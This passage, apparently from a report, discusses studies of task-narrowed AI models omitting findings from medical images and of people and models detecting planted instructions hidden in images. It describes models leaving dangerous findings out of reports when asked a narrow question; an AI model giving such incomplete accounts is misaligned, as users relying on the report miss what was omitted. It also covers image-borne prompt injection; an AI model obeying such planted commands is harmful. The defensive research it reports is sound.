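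The request for a transcript can also cause omissions. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether models given a narrow task leave out things they would otherwise report. One experiment used 12 medical images, mostly chest X-rays. Each test image had either a yellow star or a translucent disc added to one lung. Shin asked four models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial.

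With the open request, the models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases. When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. The disc results were similar, although Sonnet still mentioned the disc in 70% of cases. Two of the 12 scenes turned out to be duplicates and two were not X-rays, but the difference remained when Shin excluded them.

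An experiment with 64 written scenarios used a more realistic request. Each scenario described a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When Shin asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of cases and Haiku in 53%. When asked for all significant findings, all four models mentioned it nearly every time.

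A model may detect the star but leave it out because the user asked only about ribs. Shin compares such omissions with the gorilla experiments, where people also miss things because of the task they were given. But Shin measures only what the models report, so the omissions don't show whether the models failed to detect something. Either way, someone relying on the report doesn't learn about what was left out. The size of the effect varied widely across the seven models in the full study, and one usually reported the dangerous findings regardless of the task.

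Shin's remedy was a second model call with an open-ended question, which recovered every omitted finding in a test of 24 scenarios. Similarly, a platform that asks a model whether a photograph breaks its rules could look for hidden text by separately asking for all the writing in the photograph. But this would recover only text that the model can read, and these models had little difficulty detecting the star or the dangerous findings when asked.

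### Where human judgement helps

People are better than models at reading squint text, and they can also judge what the text is for. Many instructions in images are legitimate, such as a copyright warning or a notice telling visitors to use another entrance. In Nakibly and Babo's GitHub survey, for example, the researchers rejected nearly all of the labels the model had assigned to mark attacks.

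Some models can also take context into account. Lee and Choi took planted commands that a model had correctly flagged and changed the user's request to ask for exactly what the command said. GPT-5.6-luna then stopped flagging the command in 99.9% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 58.7%. A person reviewing Qwen's warnings could presumably dismiss many of the false ones if they could see the user's request as well as the image.

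Such a reviewer also needs to know which words caused the warning. Lee and Choi had the model transcribe the area it had marked, without showing it the words it had quoted earlier, and compared the transcription with the quote. If the two didn't match, software searched for a better location. This can keep a reviewer from looking at the wrong part of the page, but it can't recover text that the model missed or misquoted.

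The strongest practical argument against human inspection is the volume of images. A model can filter them first, which also makes hidden text more common among the images a person checks. Suppose a model flags 72% of the images with hidden text, about the share of planted instructions that GPT-5.6-luna detected in screenshots, and wrongly flags 1% of the images without it. Of the million images in the earlier example, a person would then check about 10,000, and about one in 140 of those would contain hidden text, compared with one in 10,000 without the filter.

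If the person caught 70% of the hidden text in the flagged images, they would find about 50 of the original 100 cases. A reviewer who checked every image would find 70 if they stayed at 70%, or 27 if their performance fell as far as it did in the game. The 28 cases that weren't flagged would never reach the reviewer, and they would probably include most of the squint text, which a person is best placed to catch.
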